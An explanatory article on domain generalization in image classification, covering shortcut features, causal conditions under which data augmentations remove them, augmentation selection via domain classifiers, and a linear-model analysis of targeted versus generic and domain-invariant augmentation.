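# Data augmentation for domain generalization: which augmentations remove shortcut features

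## What are domain generalization, shortcut features and data augmentation?

Domain generalization is the problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it also works on sources it wasn't trained on. Photographs from camera traps show how hard this can be. Biologists monitor animal populations with these fixed cameras, which take a picture when something warm or moving passes in front of them. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) trained a standard image classifier on photographs from ten sites in the American Southwest. At those same sites, on days left out of the training data, the classifier named the wrong animal in 19.06% of photographs. At nine other sites in the same region, with much the same species, it was wrong in 41.04%.

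Backgrounds probably explain much of the error at new sites. A camera trap never moves, so all the photographs from one site share a background, and each site has its own mix of animals. A classifier can score well at the old sites by learning which animals tend to appear against which backgrounds, but this doesn't help it at new sites. Backgrounds cannot be the whole explanation, because when Beery and colleagues cropped every photograph to a box around the animal, errors fell overall but still more than doubled between old sites and new, from 8.14% to 19.56%. Cameras also differ in angle and lighting (some use infrared, others a white flash), and cropping removes neither difference.

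The classifier was trained with data augmentation, which means that the training program altered the images at random, in this case by cropping them, flipping them left to right and distorting their colours. These alterations did not close the gap. A different alteration might have done better, depending on which features the classifier relied on and whether the alteration changed them.

### Domains and ordinary training

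A domain is a source of data with its own characteristics, such as one camera, one hospital or one drawing style. The survey *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan et al., 2021) formally defines a domain as examples drawn from one joint distribution $P_{XY}$ of images $X$ and labels $Y$, so different domains have different joint distributions. The goal of domain generalization is to train a model on several domains so that it has the lowest possible expected error on a test domain, without using any data from that test domain.

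Domain adaptation is a related but easier problem, in which the learner also sees data from the target domain, usually without labels. For example, it might see unlabelled slides from the hospital that is about to install the model. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) also distinguish domain generalization from subpopulation shift in *WILDS*, a collection of test datasets. Under subpopulation shift, every kind of test image already occurs in the training data, but in different proportions, and the aim is to do well even on the rare kinds. Many experiments on shortcuts use subpopulation shift, so results from both settings appear side by side in the literature.

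The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which picks the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on the training data:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula does not include the domain, so ERM pools the images from all cameras or hospitals. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) argues against this step because pooling and shuffling the data destroy information about which correlations hold across sources. That information would distinguish stable correlations from accidental ones.

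### Shortcuts and core features

A shortcut, or spurious feature, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the new domain. A core feature predicts the label in every domain; for an animal classifier, this is probably the animal's shape. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned location instead of shape. The paper also describes a chest X-ray classifier that had learned to recognise individual hospitals, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined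 this with each hospital's rate of pneumonia. It predicted pneumonia reasonably well at those hospitals despite having learned little about the disease.

A test set split at random from the same data as the training set cannot reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. Statistical analysis of the training data cannot in general identify the shortcut either, because two causal models can generate identical training data but differ in which feature is stable. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) starts from this result in its work on removing shortcuts. Identifying the shortcut therefore requires outside information: data from several domains, an annotation of the suspected shortcut, or a person's knowledge of which features should matter.

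### Four kinds of feature

It is tempting to say that whatever varies between domains is a shortcut and should go. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, argue that this is too crude, because some of what varies between domains is useful. They treat an image as a function of four kinds of feature,

$$x = f(O, N, R, S),$$

and sort these by whether they depend on the label and whether they depend on the domain.

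| Feature | Depends on the label? | Depends on the domain? | Camera traps | Tumour slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, $O$ | yes | no | the animal itself | the shape of the cells |
| Noise, $N$ | no | no | which way the animal faces | which way up the tissue lies |
| Robust domain-dependent, $R$ | yes | yes | habitat, such as savanna or forest | tissue features tied to cancer stage |
| Spurious domain-dependent, $S$ | no | yes | whether the scene has two trees or three | stain colour |

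Habitat belongs in the third row because wild African elephants do not live in Guatemalan forests. A leafy background is therefore evidence against "elephant" at any camera, and it matters most when the animal is blurred or half hidden. Cancer stage is the equivalent feature in the slides. Hospitals differ in how advanced their patients' cancers are, and the stage shows in the tissue in ways that help to identify tumours.

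The "yes" and "no" in the label column refer to the whole population of domains, including those the model has yet to see. Whether a feature is robust or a shortcut therefore depends on where people intend to use the model, and can't be determined from the pixels alone. Grass behind a cow is a robust feature if the model will only be used on farms, but it is a shortcut if the model has to recognise cows on beaches, the example Geirhos and colleagues use.

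### Three kinds of augmentation

Data augmentation replaces a training image with a randomly altered version and keeps the original label. If the alteration makes a feature vary independently of the label, that feature no longer helps lower the training loss. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes hand-designed augmentation as an attempt to imitate the process that generates images from attributes such as shape, colour and hospital, so its success depends on how good the imitation is.

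With the four kinds of feature in hand, Gao and colleagues define three kinds of augmentation by what each one redraws at random (a prime marks the redrawn part):

- A generic augmentation, $f(O, N', R, S)$, changes only noise. People designed these for ordinary accuracy with no particular shortcut in mind. A horizontal flip is the model case: animals face left about as often at one camera as at another.
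- A domain-invariant augmentation, $f(O, N, R', S')$, tries to randomise everything that differs between domains. Pasting a cut-out animal on to a background from any camera at all would do this, and the habitat would go along with the trees.
- A targeted augmentation, $f(O, N, R, S')$, randomises the spurious domain-dependent features and leaves the robust ones alone.

One targeted augmentation for camera-trap photos pastes each animal only on to backgrounds from training cameras that have also photographed its species. An elephant can be pasted on to a different savanna background, but not on to one from Guatemala. Another, for tumour slides, shifts the image's colour along the axes of haematoxylin and eosin, the two dyes that laboratories use to stain tissue, which leaves the shape of the cells intact.

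The three kinds are idealisations. Colour distortion, for example, counts as generic because its designers wanted to improve ordinary accuracy, but colour often varies between domains. Gao and colleagues prove how the three kinds affect error on new domains in a linear model.

### Why ordinary training picks up shortcuts

The simplest reason models learn shortcuts is that shortcuts predict the label, and ERM, which minimises training error, favours any feature that does so. Colored MNIST, a dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues built from images of handwritten digits, shows how this happens. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and each digit is either red or green. *Fishr* (2021), a later paper on training methods, gives the proportions. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that reads the digit's shape perfectly matches the label 75% of the time. Colour agrees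 with the label for 90% of the images in one training domain and 80% in the other, so a model that minimises training error should use colour. In the test domain, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

Real shortcuts are often less predictive than the core feature, but networks rely on them anyway. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) explain this by separating a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily the network can extract it. In one experiment they drew a circle and a square on each image and made the colour of each shape predictive of the label. A standard network, ResNet-18, relied on the larger shape more than an optimal classifier would, even when the larger shape was the less reliable of the two. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single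 hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more. Backgrounds usually take up more of a photograph than animals do, which may be part of why networks rely on backgrounds.

In earlier experiments on synthetic data, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) found that networks relied exclusively on the simplest feature, even when every complex feature predicted the label better. A feature's availability also depends on its predictivity, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the label strengthens.

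LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove how this can happen during training for a small two-layer network. The true label depends on whether two binary inputs agree, so neither input predicts the label on its own. A third input matches the label in most examples. The network learns this third input first, and exponentially fast. Soon it classifies the matching majority confidently, the loss on those examples becomes small, and learning slows before the network has learned the true rule. Accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and to zero where it does not, even with roughly enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. The proof needs the share of mismatched examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When that share stays fixed, preliminary evidence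 suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut.

In domain generalization, shortcut features also arise because there are usually few training domains. The tumour data, for example, has three training hospitals. Most patients at two of them have earlier-stage cancer, while nearly half of those at the third have later-stage cancer, and the hospitals' slides also differ in stain colour. The third hospital's stain is therefore associated with advanced disease in these data. The association has no biological basis, but with only three hospitals, some stain was bound to be associated with advanced disease. More slides from the same three hospitals would only confirm the association. Adding hospitals, or altering the images to randomise the stain, would break it. Gao and colleagues call this problem the finite-domain effect and point out that it persists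 even with infinitely many examples per domain.

The camera-trap experiments at least partly support this account. Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and then all of the cropped images from each site, and accuracy at new sites rose from 80.6% to 83.0% to 83.4%, so the second doubling added only 0.4 percentage points. Going from two training sites to ten also made little difference, which fits the account less well, although they expected the gap to narrow with many more than ten.

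### The datasets that recur

Experimenters planted the shortcuts in Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, and know exactly what the shortcuts are. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water or land backgrounds, mostly the matching ones. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces. The usual task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the shortcut is gender. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

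The other three datasets are split by source and come with no list of shortcuts. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same object classes, and a model is trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth. iWildCam, in Koh and colleagues' version, has 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, with 182 possible labels, including "empty"; 243 cameras supply the training images and 48 others supply the main test images. Camelyon17 has 455,954 small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to predict whether a patch from a hospital not seen in training contains tumour.

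Wiles and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shift between training and test data. In a spurious correlation, an attribute is correlated with the label in training but not at test, like the background in Waterbirds. In an unseen data shift, the test images have attribute values that never occurred in training, such as a new hospital. Low-data drift falls between the two, because some attribute values are rare in training. A method that works on a planted shortcut may not work on images from a new hospital, and Koh and colleagues built their collection largely because of that concern.

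### How to measure success

In-domain accuracy is accuracy on new images from the training domains, which in iWildCam are images from the same cameras on different days. Out-of-domain accuracy is accuracy on images from domains absent from training. A gap between the two is the usual sign that a model has learned features specific to the training domains.

Where the shortcut is known, researchers instead use worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. They give each image a group label that records its shortcut value, and form one group for every combination of class label and shortcut value. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each type of bird on each background. Average accuracy can hide poor performance on the groups that contradict the shortcut, because those groups are small. One ERM model that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds had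 an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

Studies on iWildCam mostly report macro F1. The F1 score for a species is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of photographs labeled as that species that really show it) and recall (the share of photographs showing the species that the model labels correctly). Macro F1 averages these scores with equal weight for every species, however rare. This is useful because ecologists often care most about rare animals, and because about a third of the photographs contain no animal, which can keep accuracy high even when the model identifies animals poorly. When Koh and colleagues tested their ERM model on new cameras instead of familiar ones, its accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, but its macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0. They think the model likely overfitted to particular species at particular places. They also caution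 that macro F1 depends on which species appear in a test set, so part of the difference between two sets of cameras can come from the species they photographed.

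## When does an augmentation remove a shortcut, and can this be tested in advance?

Whether an augmentation removes a shortcut while keeping the useful features detectable depends on what caused each feature in the image. In *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021) derived a condition for this from a causal model of how images arise. They also proposed a way to choose augmentations without data from the new domain.

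### Why features of the domain predict the label

In their model, a hidden common cause $c$ influences both the domain $d$ and the label $y$. For photographs of cows and camels, the common cause might be the country. A photograph from Switzerland is more likely to show a cow than a camel, and more likely to show green pasture than desert, so animal and landscape are correlated although neither causes the other. The domain causes some features of the image, $h_d$, such as the colours of the landscape, and the label causes others, $h_y$, such as the animal's shape. The image is a function of both, $x = f(h_d, h_y)$. Since $h_d$ helps to predict $y$ in the training data, a classifier trained with ERM is likely to use it and then fail on a camel in a pasture.

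The direct remedy would be to intervene on the domain, which means setting it from outside, regardless of its usual causes. This would cut its link to the common cause and make it independent of the label, so that $p(y \mid do(d)) = p(y)$. But it would require, for example, taking a cow to a desert and photographing it there. Intervening on the features $h_d$ would work equally well, because the domain affects the image only through them, but it would still require physically changing the scene, such as by bringing sand to a pasture. Ilse and colleagues argue that random changes to existing photographs can sometimes have the same effect.

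In this model, every feature caused by the domain is a shortcut. The model therefore cannot represent features like habitat, which vary between domains but still help with prediction in new ones.

### When an altered image is as good as an experiment

The condition that they require is

$$\text{aug}(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y).$$

An augmentation simulates an experiment if altering the finished image always gives the same result as changing the features caused by the domain before the image is made and leaving the features caused by the label alone. Ilse and colleagues call this property intervention-augmentation equivariance.

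The coloured digits of Colored MNIST make a good worked case. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0° and green at 120°. Let $h_d$ be the hue of a digit and $h_y$ its shape. Rotating every hue in the image by a random angle $g$ gives exactly the image that would have resulted from drawing the same digit in a different ink:

$$\text{aug}(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(h_d + g,\; h_y).$$

If $g$ is uniform between 0° and 360°, the new hue is also uniform, whether the digit started out red or green. Colour then carries no information about the label, and the shape is untouched. (Colour in this dataset depends on the label directly, which departs slightly from the causal model above, but a full hue rotation breaks the dependence either way.)

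But equivariance alone isn't enough. Suppose $g$ only ranges from −30° to 30°. The equation still holds, yet digits that were red now have hues between −30° and 30° and those that were green between 90° and 150°, so a network can still tell them apart perfectly. The equation guarantees that the shape survives, but removing the shortcut also requires the augmentation to randomise it widely enough.

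The equation can also fail. A strong colour change on a tumour slide might remove the contrast that makes the cell nuclei visible, which would alter $h_y$ as well as $h_d$. Ilse and colleagues concede that in real applications there is usually no way to confirm that an augmentation changes all of $h_d$ and none of $h_y$.

### What if the augmentation also damages useful features?

To see how much such errors matter, they simulated data from a linear version of the model, in which $c$, $d$, $y$, $h_d$ and $h_y$ each have five dimensions. A linear regression predicted the sum of the entries of $y$ from all ten feature dimensions. In the test data, they drew $d$ independently of the common cause, so $h_d$ no longer predicted $y$. The augmentation added random noise, uniform between −10 and 10, to some dimensions of $h_d$ and some of $h_y$.

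Adding noise to all five domain-caused dimensions and no others gave the best result in the experiment, with a test error that matched that of a regression trained on the label-caused features alone. Adding noise to label-caused dimensions raised the error, but the model still beat plain ERM as long as at least three of the five domain-caused dimensions also received noise. An imperfect augmentation can therefore be worth using if it damages the shortcut more than it damages the core features.

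A short calculation explains why noise has this effect in a linear model. If a feature $x$ has coefficient $w$ and receives independent noise $\varepsilon$ with mean zero, the expected squared error becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[(y - w(x+\varepsilon))^2] = \mathbb{E}[(y - wx)^2] + w^2\,\text{Var}(\varepsilon).$$

The noise acts as a penalty on $w$. Here the variance is about 33, so relying on a noised feature greatly increases the loss, and the regression moves its weight to the remaining predictive features. When the noise covers only one or two domain-caused dimensions, some of that weight can move to the domain-caused dimensions without noise.

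In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for a linear model in which a hidden variable affects both the input and the outcome. Their augmentation adds noise only along directions that the true function ignores, so it does not penalize the true coefficients. With unlimited data, training on the augmented inputs never gives coefficients further from the true ones than ERM does, and it gives closer ones exactly when the noise moves the inputs along spurious features. In this model, an augmentation that preserves the label is therefore harmless, but it removes a shortcut only if it perturbs the shortcut feature, whether by design or by chance.

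When the shortcut is unknown, Akbar and colleagues suggest applying every available label-preserving augmentation, in the hope that some will disrupt it. They also found that small random changes to hue, brightness, contrast, saturation and position gave substantially higher test accuracy on Colored MNIST than ERM. Narrow randomisation can therefore help in practice, even where a perfectly trained network could still detect the colour.

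### How many alterations are enough?

A set of augmentations might randomise one shortcut and miss others. *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2022) defines a complete set as one in which no transformation changes the core feature and, for any two images with the same core feature, some finite sequence of the transformations turns one into the other. For example, if such images differed only by rotation in whole degrees, a single one-degree rotation would be a complete set, because repeating it reaches every angle.

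They prove that data from one domain are enough if the set of transformations is complete. Among all models whose output stays the same under every transformation in the set, the one with the lowest loss on the training domain also has the lowest possible worst-case loss over all domains in which the core feature determines the label in the same way. They acknowledge that a complete set may be hard to obtain. For photographs of animals, it would have to include every change of background, lighting, camera and pose that leaves the animal's identity unchanged.

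The theorem requires the model's output to stay the same when an image is altered, and ordinary training (ERM) on altered images doesn't enforce this. In one of their experiments, each of ten digit classes had its own colours in training, and the colours were random at test. They added the original black-and-white digits as altered versions of the training images. ERM reached 13.3% accuracy on the test images, barely above chance. When they also penalised differences between the model's outputs for a coloured digit and its black-and-white version, accuracy rose to 96.9%. ERM probably failed because a network can use colour on the coloured images and shape on the black-and-white ones. Adding black-and-white copies leaves colour just as predictive among the coloured images, whereas recolouring those images at random would make it less predictive.

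The same thing happened on PACS, to a lesser degree. CycleGAN, an image generator, was trained to redraw each training image in the styles of the other training domains. ERM averaged 85.5% without the redrawn images and about 85.7% with them, and adding the penalty raised the average to 88.4%.

### What does a network keep when augmentations vary everything else?

A stronger theoretical result exists for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images by giving two versions of the same image similar representations. The theorem comes from von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They divide the features behind an image into content $c$, which the augmentation never changes, and style $s$, which it sometimes changes. The network $g$ minimises

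$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H(g(x)),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the altered version of $x$. The first term pulls the two representations together. The second, the entropy $H$, spreads the representations of different images apart, so that the network can't satisfy the first term by giving every image the same output. They prove that the resulting representation contains all the information about the content and depends on nothing else. The proof needs these assumptions:

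- A smooth function with a smooth inverse turns the features into the image, so different features always give different images.
- The features are continuous, and almost every combination of content and style has positive probability density.
- The augmentation leaves the content exactly as it was.
- Each style feature has some chance of changing, and when it changes it can take any value in some region around its old one.
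- The number of content features is known, the data are unlimited, and training finds the global minimum.

Roughly, if the representation depended on a style feature, some augmentations would change it, and the first term would be above zero. If it left out some of the content, it would be less spread out than it could be. A representation that encodes only the content and is spread evenly over the output space does as well as possible on both terms, so every other optimum must share these properties.

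The theorem is relevant to shortcuts because content and style can be correlated, although its second assumption rules out a shortcut that always accompanies its class. A bigger limitation is that "content" means whatever the augmentations leave unchanged. If no augmentation changes the background, the background is content, and the network keeps it along with the animal's shape.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested image augmentations on rendered images of seven kinds of object, with known positions, rotations and hues. With small random crops alone, the learned representation predicted the background's hue perfectly, but its score for predicting the object's class was 0.14, no better than guessing. Colour distortion alone gave a class score of 0.42. Using both gave 1.00, and the representation kept almost no information about the background hue. Changing the hues or positions in the renderer,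 rather than altering the finished image, gave a class score of 1.00 every time.

The theorem assumes that augmentations are applied in the renderer, but applying them to the finished image can have different effects. For example, image-level colour distortion creates combinations of colours that the renderer never produces, and image-level rotation changes an object's position as well as its orientation. Real augmentations also change some features much more than others, and *InfoNCE* (2024) addresses this mismatch with a modified training loss. The loss preserved more style information but made classification somewhat worse.

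Other work relaxes the assumptions. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (2024) does not require knowing the number of content features, and *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) does not assume that the hidden features are statistically independent. Both methods learn from several domains and need the distribution of styles to differ enough between them.

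Even when the theorem holds, it recovers the content without separating its individual features. Each coordinate of the representation may mix the animal's shape with a background that no augmentation changed, so deleting a coordinate wouldn't remove the background. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) proves that augmentations can separate the features if the augmentation strengths vary from image to image, the learner knows those strengths, and each feature's variance responds to them differently. The proof assumes that the features follow a Gaussian distribution around a mean for each image. The image experiments used simple sprites and augmentations aimed at features Smith already knew, so the method still requires that knowledge.

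### Choosing augmentations with a domain classifier

Ilse and colleagues wanted a test that needs less prior knowledge. If an augmentation randomises the domain-caused features, they reasoned, it should become harder to tell which domain an image came from. They started with ten augmentations: changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, rotation, translation, scaling, shearing, and vertical and horizontal flips. The procedure has three steps:

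1. Split the images from the training domains into a training set and a validation set.
2. For each augmentation in turn, train a classifier to predict the domain from training images altered in that way, and record its accuracy on the validation set.
3. Average the accuracy over five runs with different random seeds. Select the augmentation with the lowest average, along with any others within its standard error.

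They then trained an ordinary classifier for the real task with the selected augmentations. Rotated MNIST, one of their three image datasets, contains handwritten digits rotated by 0°, 30°, 60° or 90°, and each angle is a domain. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the domains left out of training.

| Dataset | Selected augmentations | ERM | With selected augmentations | With all augmentations |
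|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | rotation | 85.7 | 95.9 | 70.5 |
| Colored MNIST | hue, translation | 17.1 | 74.1 | 65.4 |
| PACS | brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | 67.1 | 74.9 | 58.8 |

The absolute numbers are mainly of historical interest, since the PACS network was AlexNet, a design from 2012. The gains over ERM appeared where the causal account predicts them. On Rotated MNIST, ERM was already above 93% when the held-out angle lay between two training angles, and almost all of the gain came from holding out 0° or 90°. Rotation can turn a 6 into something close to a 9, but this evidently did little harm. On PACS, accuracy on sketches rose from 54.1% to 72.2%, while accuracy on photographs barely changed. Sketches have almost no colour, so a model that relied on colour would have done badly on them.

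On Colored MNIST, 74.1% is close to the 75% that a classifier would get by recognizing every shape correctly, since some labels are deliberately wrong. Two training methods designed to resist shortcuts, invariant risk minimization and risk extrapolation (REx), reached 66.9% and 68.7%, even with settings tuned on the test domain.

The last column is evidence against applying every available augmentation. On Rotated MNIST and PACS, using them all was worse than using none. Random rotation alone caused a drastic drop on PACS, probably because animals and people are usually upright and the model uses this. A rotated horse is still a horse, but a model that ignores orientation loses information that would have helped on sketches, where horses are also upright. An augmentation can therefore preserve the label and still destroy useful information. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Akbar and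 colleagues, which concerns the distance to the true causal function in a linear model with unlimited data.

### What the domain classifier misses

The selection procedure measures how much domain information an augmentation destroys, but not how much label information. An augmentation that turned every image a uniform grey would reduce domain accuracy to chance, so the procedure would select it. The procedure avoids such results mainly because the people who listed the candidates left out anything so destructive.

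A less obvious failure occurs when the label is more common in some domains than in others. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of slides, and 80% of the slides from one contain tumour but only 20% from the other. Someone who ignored the stain and looked only at the cells could still guess the hospital correctly 80% of the time. An augmentation that randomised the stain perfectly and preserved the cells would therefore leave domain accuracy at 80%, while heavy blurring might reduce it to 50%, so the procedure would select the blurring. Ilse and colleagues raise a version of this problem with methods that force representations to be the same in all domains, but their own selection rule has it too. Training a separate domain classifier for each class would avoid this problem, but the rule would still favour augmentations that erase habitat.

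The procedure may also be unreliable when domains differ in several ways at once. The styles in PACS differ in outline and texture as well as colour, so a domain classifier may still be able to tell them apart after an augmentation has randomised the colours. Domain accuracy might then barely fall, even if the augmentation had removed an important shortcut. Because the procedure tests augmentations one at a time, it could rank a useful one barely above a useless one.

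On Colored MNIST, the domain classifier could do little better than chance. The two training domains differ only in how often colour agrees with the label, which is 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The classifier's input includes the digit's shape but not the label, and shape matches the label 75% of the time. Colour therefore agrees with shape in $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 65\%$ of images in one domain and 70% in the other, so even the best possible classifier would name the domain correctly only 52.5% of the time. The procedure had to compare ten augmentations using accuracies at most 2.5 percentage points above chance, which may be why it selected translation along with hue, although translation doesn't change colour.

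Label accuracy on the training domains can't show on its own whether an augmentation removed a shortcut or damaged useful features. On Colored MNIST, the selected augmentations lowered that accuracy from 87.4% to 72.1% because the model could no longer use colour, but an augmentation that mangled the digits' shapes would lower it too. Holding out one of the training domains for testing helps only if the shortcut stops predicting the label there. In Colored MNIST it doesn't, since colour predicts the label well in both training domains.

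## Why do standard augmentations leave domain-specific shortcuts in place?

Most programs for training image classifiers flip and crop the images by default, whether or not this randomises a shortcut. A flipped photograph from a camera trap still shows the same trees behind the animal, and a flipped tumour slide still has its hospital's stain colour. Gao and colleagues analysed the consequences in a linear model, where they could bound the error in new domains for each of their three kinds of augmentation.

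### A linear model of domains

In this model, every domain has its own values for a set of attributes. Some attributes are robust, like a camera's habitat, and others are spurious, like the number of trees in view. For domain $d$, the vectors $\mu_R^{(d)}$ and $\mu_S^{(d)}$ hold these two sets of values, and every entry is an independent draw from a normal distribution:

$$\mu_R^{(d)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2 I), \qquad \mu_S^{(d)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2 I).$$

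An image is simply the four kinds of feature side by side, $x = [O, N, R, S]$. The object features $O$ and the noise features $N$ have the same distribution in every domain. The other two are blurred readings of the domain's attributes:

$$R \mid d \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_R^{(d)}, \sigma^2 I), \qquad S \mid d \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_S^{(d)}, \sigma^2 I).$$

The label is a number instead of a class, and it depends on the object and the robust attributes:

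$$y = \beta_O^\top O + \beta_R^\top \mu_R^{(d)} + \varepsilon.$$

The label depends on the true habitat, $\mu_R^{(d)}$, but the classifier receives only $R$, a noisy reading of it. The ratio $\gamma^2 = \tau^2/\sigma^2$ compares the variation between domains with the variation among images within a domain. Gao and colleagues assume this ratio is above 1.

The analysis covers least-squares training on $D$ domains with unlimited images from each, so any remaining error comes from having too few domains. The training domains are a random sample of all domains, and the aim is a low average error on new ones. The theorem about complete sets of transformations instead concerned error on the worst possible domain.

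### How a shortage of domains creates a shortcut

Across all possible domains, the spurious features carry no information about the label, but among the $D$ training domains, spurious and robust attributes are correlated by accident. The correlation for any one pair is typically only about $1/\sqrt{D}$, or 0.07 with 200 domains, but many spurious attributes together can predict a robust attribute much better. With 500 spurious attributes and 200 domains, some weighted sum of them matches any given robust attribute exactly in every training domain, because this only requires solving 200 equations with 500 unknowns. In effect, a model can identify the camera from details of the background and infer the habitat from the camera.

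Least squares gives weight to the background details because $R$ is an imprecise measure of the habitat and, at the training cameras, those details add information about it. At a new camera the same details are unrelated to the habitat, so the prediction becomes less accurate.

The finite-domain effect also has a compact mathematical form. Let $\mu^{(d)}$ contain all the attributes of domain $d$, let $\beta = [\beta_R, 0]$ be their true weights, and let

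$$M = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \mu^{(d)}\mu^{(d)\top}.$$

Ordinary training then gives the domain-dependent features the weights

$$\hat\theta = (\sigma^2 I + M)^{-1} M \beta.$$

With infinitely many domains, $M$ equals $\tau^2 I$, and the weights become $\frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\beta$, which are the best possible. They are zero for the spurious features and a little below $\beta_R$ for the robust ones because $R$ is blurred. With finitely many domains, accidental correlations appear as off-diagonal entries in $M$ and move some weight from robust features to spurious ones. $M$ does not depend on the number of images per domain, so more images from the same cameras can't help.

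### Error in new domains under each kind of augmentation

Gao and colleagues measure excess risk, which is the expected squared error in new domains minus that of the best possible linear model. Their three results share the factor

$$B = \frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\lVert\beta_R\rVert^2}{1+\gamma^2}.$$

Let $p_R$ be the number of robust dimensions and $p$ the total number of robust and spurious dimensions. The last column of the table shows an example with $\tau^2 = 1$, $\gamma^2 = 10$, $\lVert\beta_R\rVert = 1$, 5 robust dimensions, 500 spurious dimensions and 200 training domains.

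| Augmentation | Excess risk in new domains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None, or generic | at least $B\left(1 - \frac{D}{p}\right)$ when $D < p$ | at least 0.55 |
| Targeted | at most $B\left(\frac{1}{D} + \frac{2(p_R+2)\log(4Dp_R)}{D(1+\gamma^2 r)^2}\right)$ | at most about 0.06 |
| Domain-invariant | exactly $B$ | 0.91 |

In the second row, $r$ can be any number between 0 and 1 that satisfies $D > 2(p_R+2)\log(4Dp_R)/(1-r)^2$. With $r = 0.2$, the right-hand side is about 181, so 200 domains are enough. For comparison, the blur in $R$ alone causes an error of 0.09 in even the best possible model.

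The bound in the first row follows from counting dimensions. The attributes of 200 domains vary along at most 200 directions in a space of 505. The model can't learn how the label changes along the other 305, so it gives them no weight. Because the domains are random, on average those directions contain a share $1 - D/p$, or about 60%, of the squared length of the true weights $\beta$. The model therefore gives the robust features less than 40% of their true weight on average, whereas the best possible model gives them 91%.

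Generic augmentation resamples only $N$. With unlimited training images, the model gives $N$ no weight even without augmentation, so the augmentation does not change the trained model.

Targeted augmentation redraws $S$, which breaks the accidental correlations. The spurious features then get zero weight, so the model only has to learn 5 dimensions instead of 505 from the 200 domains. Its excess risk shrinks roughly as $\log D / D$ as the number of domains $D$ grows. By the bound in the first row, ordinary training would need at least 470 domains to reach the excess risk of 0.06 that targeted augmentation guarantees with 200.

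Targeted augmentation still needs enough domains to learn the robust features. With three training domains, like the three hospitals in the tumour data, ordinary training in this example has an excess risk of at least 0.90. Three domains are also too few for five robust dimensions, so by the same counting argument, targeted augmentation has an excess risk of at least 0.36.

Domain-invariant augmentation redraws both $R$ and $S$, so the model learns to use neither habitat nor the trees. Adding domains doesn't reduce the error caused by losing habitat information, because the augmentation removes that information from each new domain too.

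Since the figure of 0.55 is a lower bound, the theorems alone do not rank ordinary training against domain-invariant augmentation. The proof of the bound contains an exact expression that does. Along a direction in which $M$ has eigenvalue $\lambda$, the excess risk of ordinary training is that of domain-invariant augmentation multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2(\tau^2 - \lambda)}{\tau^2(\sigma^2 + \lambda)}\right)^2.$$

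This factor is 1 in the unexplored directions, where $\lambda = 0$, and below 1 in all the others if $\gamma^2 > 1$. With unlimited images, ordinary training therefore always beats domain-invariant augmentation in this model. In the example, the explored directions should add less than 0.01 to the excess risk of ordinary training, so the true excess risk is close to 0.55.

A general theorem also compares targeted augmentation with ordinary training, but its conditions are narrow. With the example's dimensions, it guarantees an advantage for targeted augmentation only between 240 and 311 domains. The separate bounds in the table show an advantage at 200 domains, and in simulations the advantage extended well beyond the guaranteed range.

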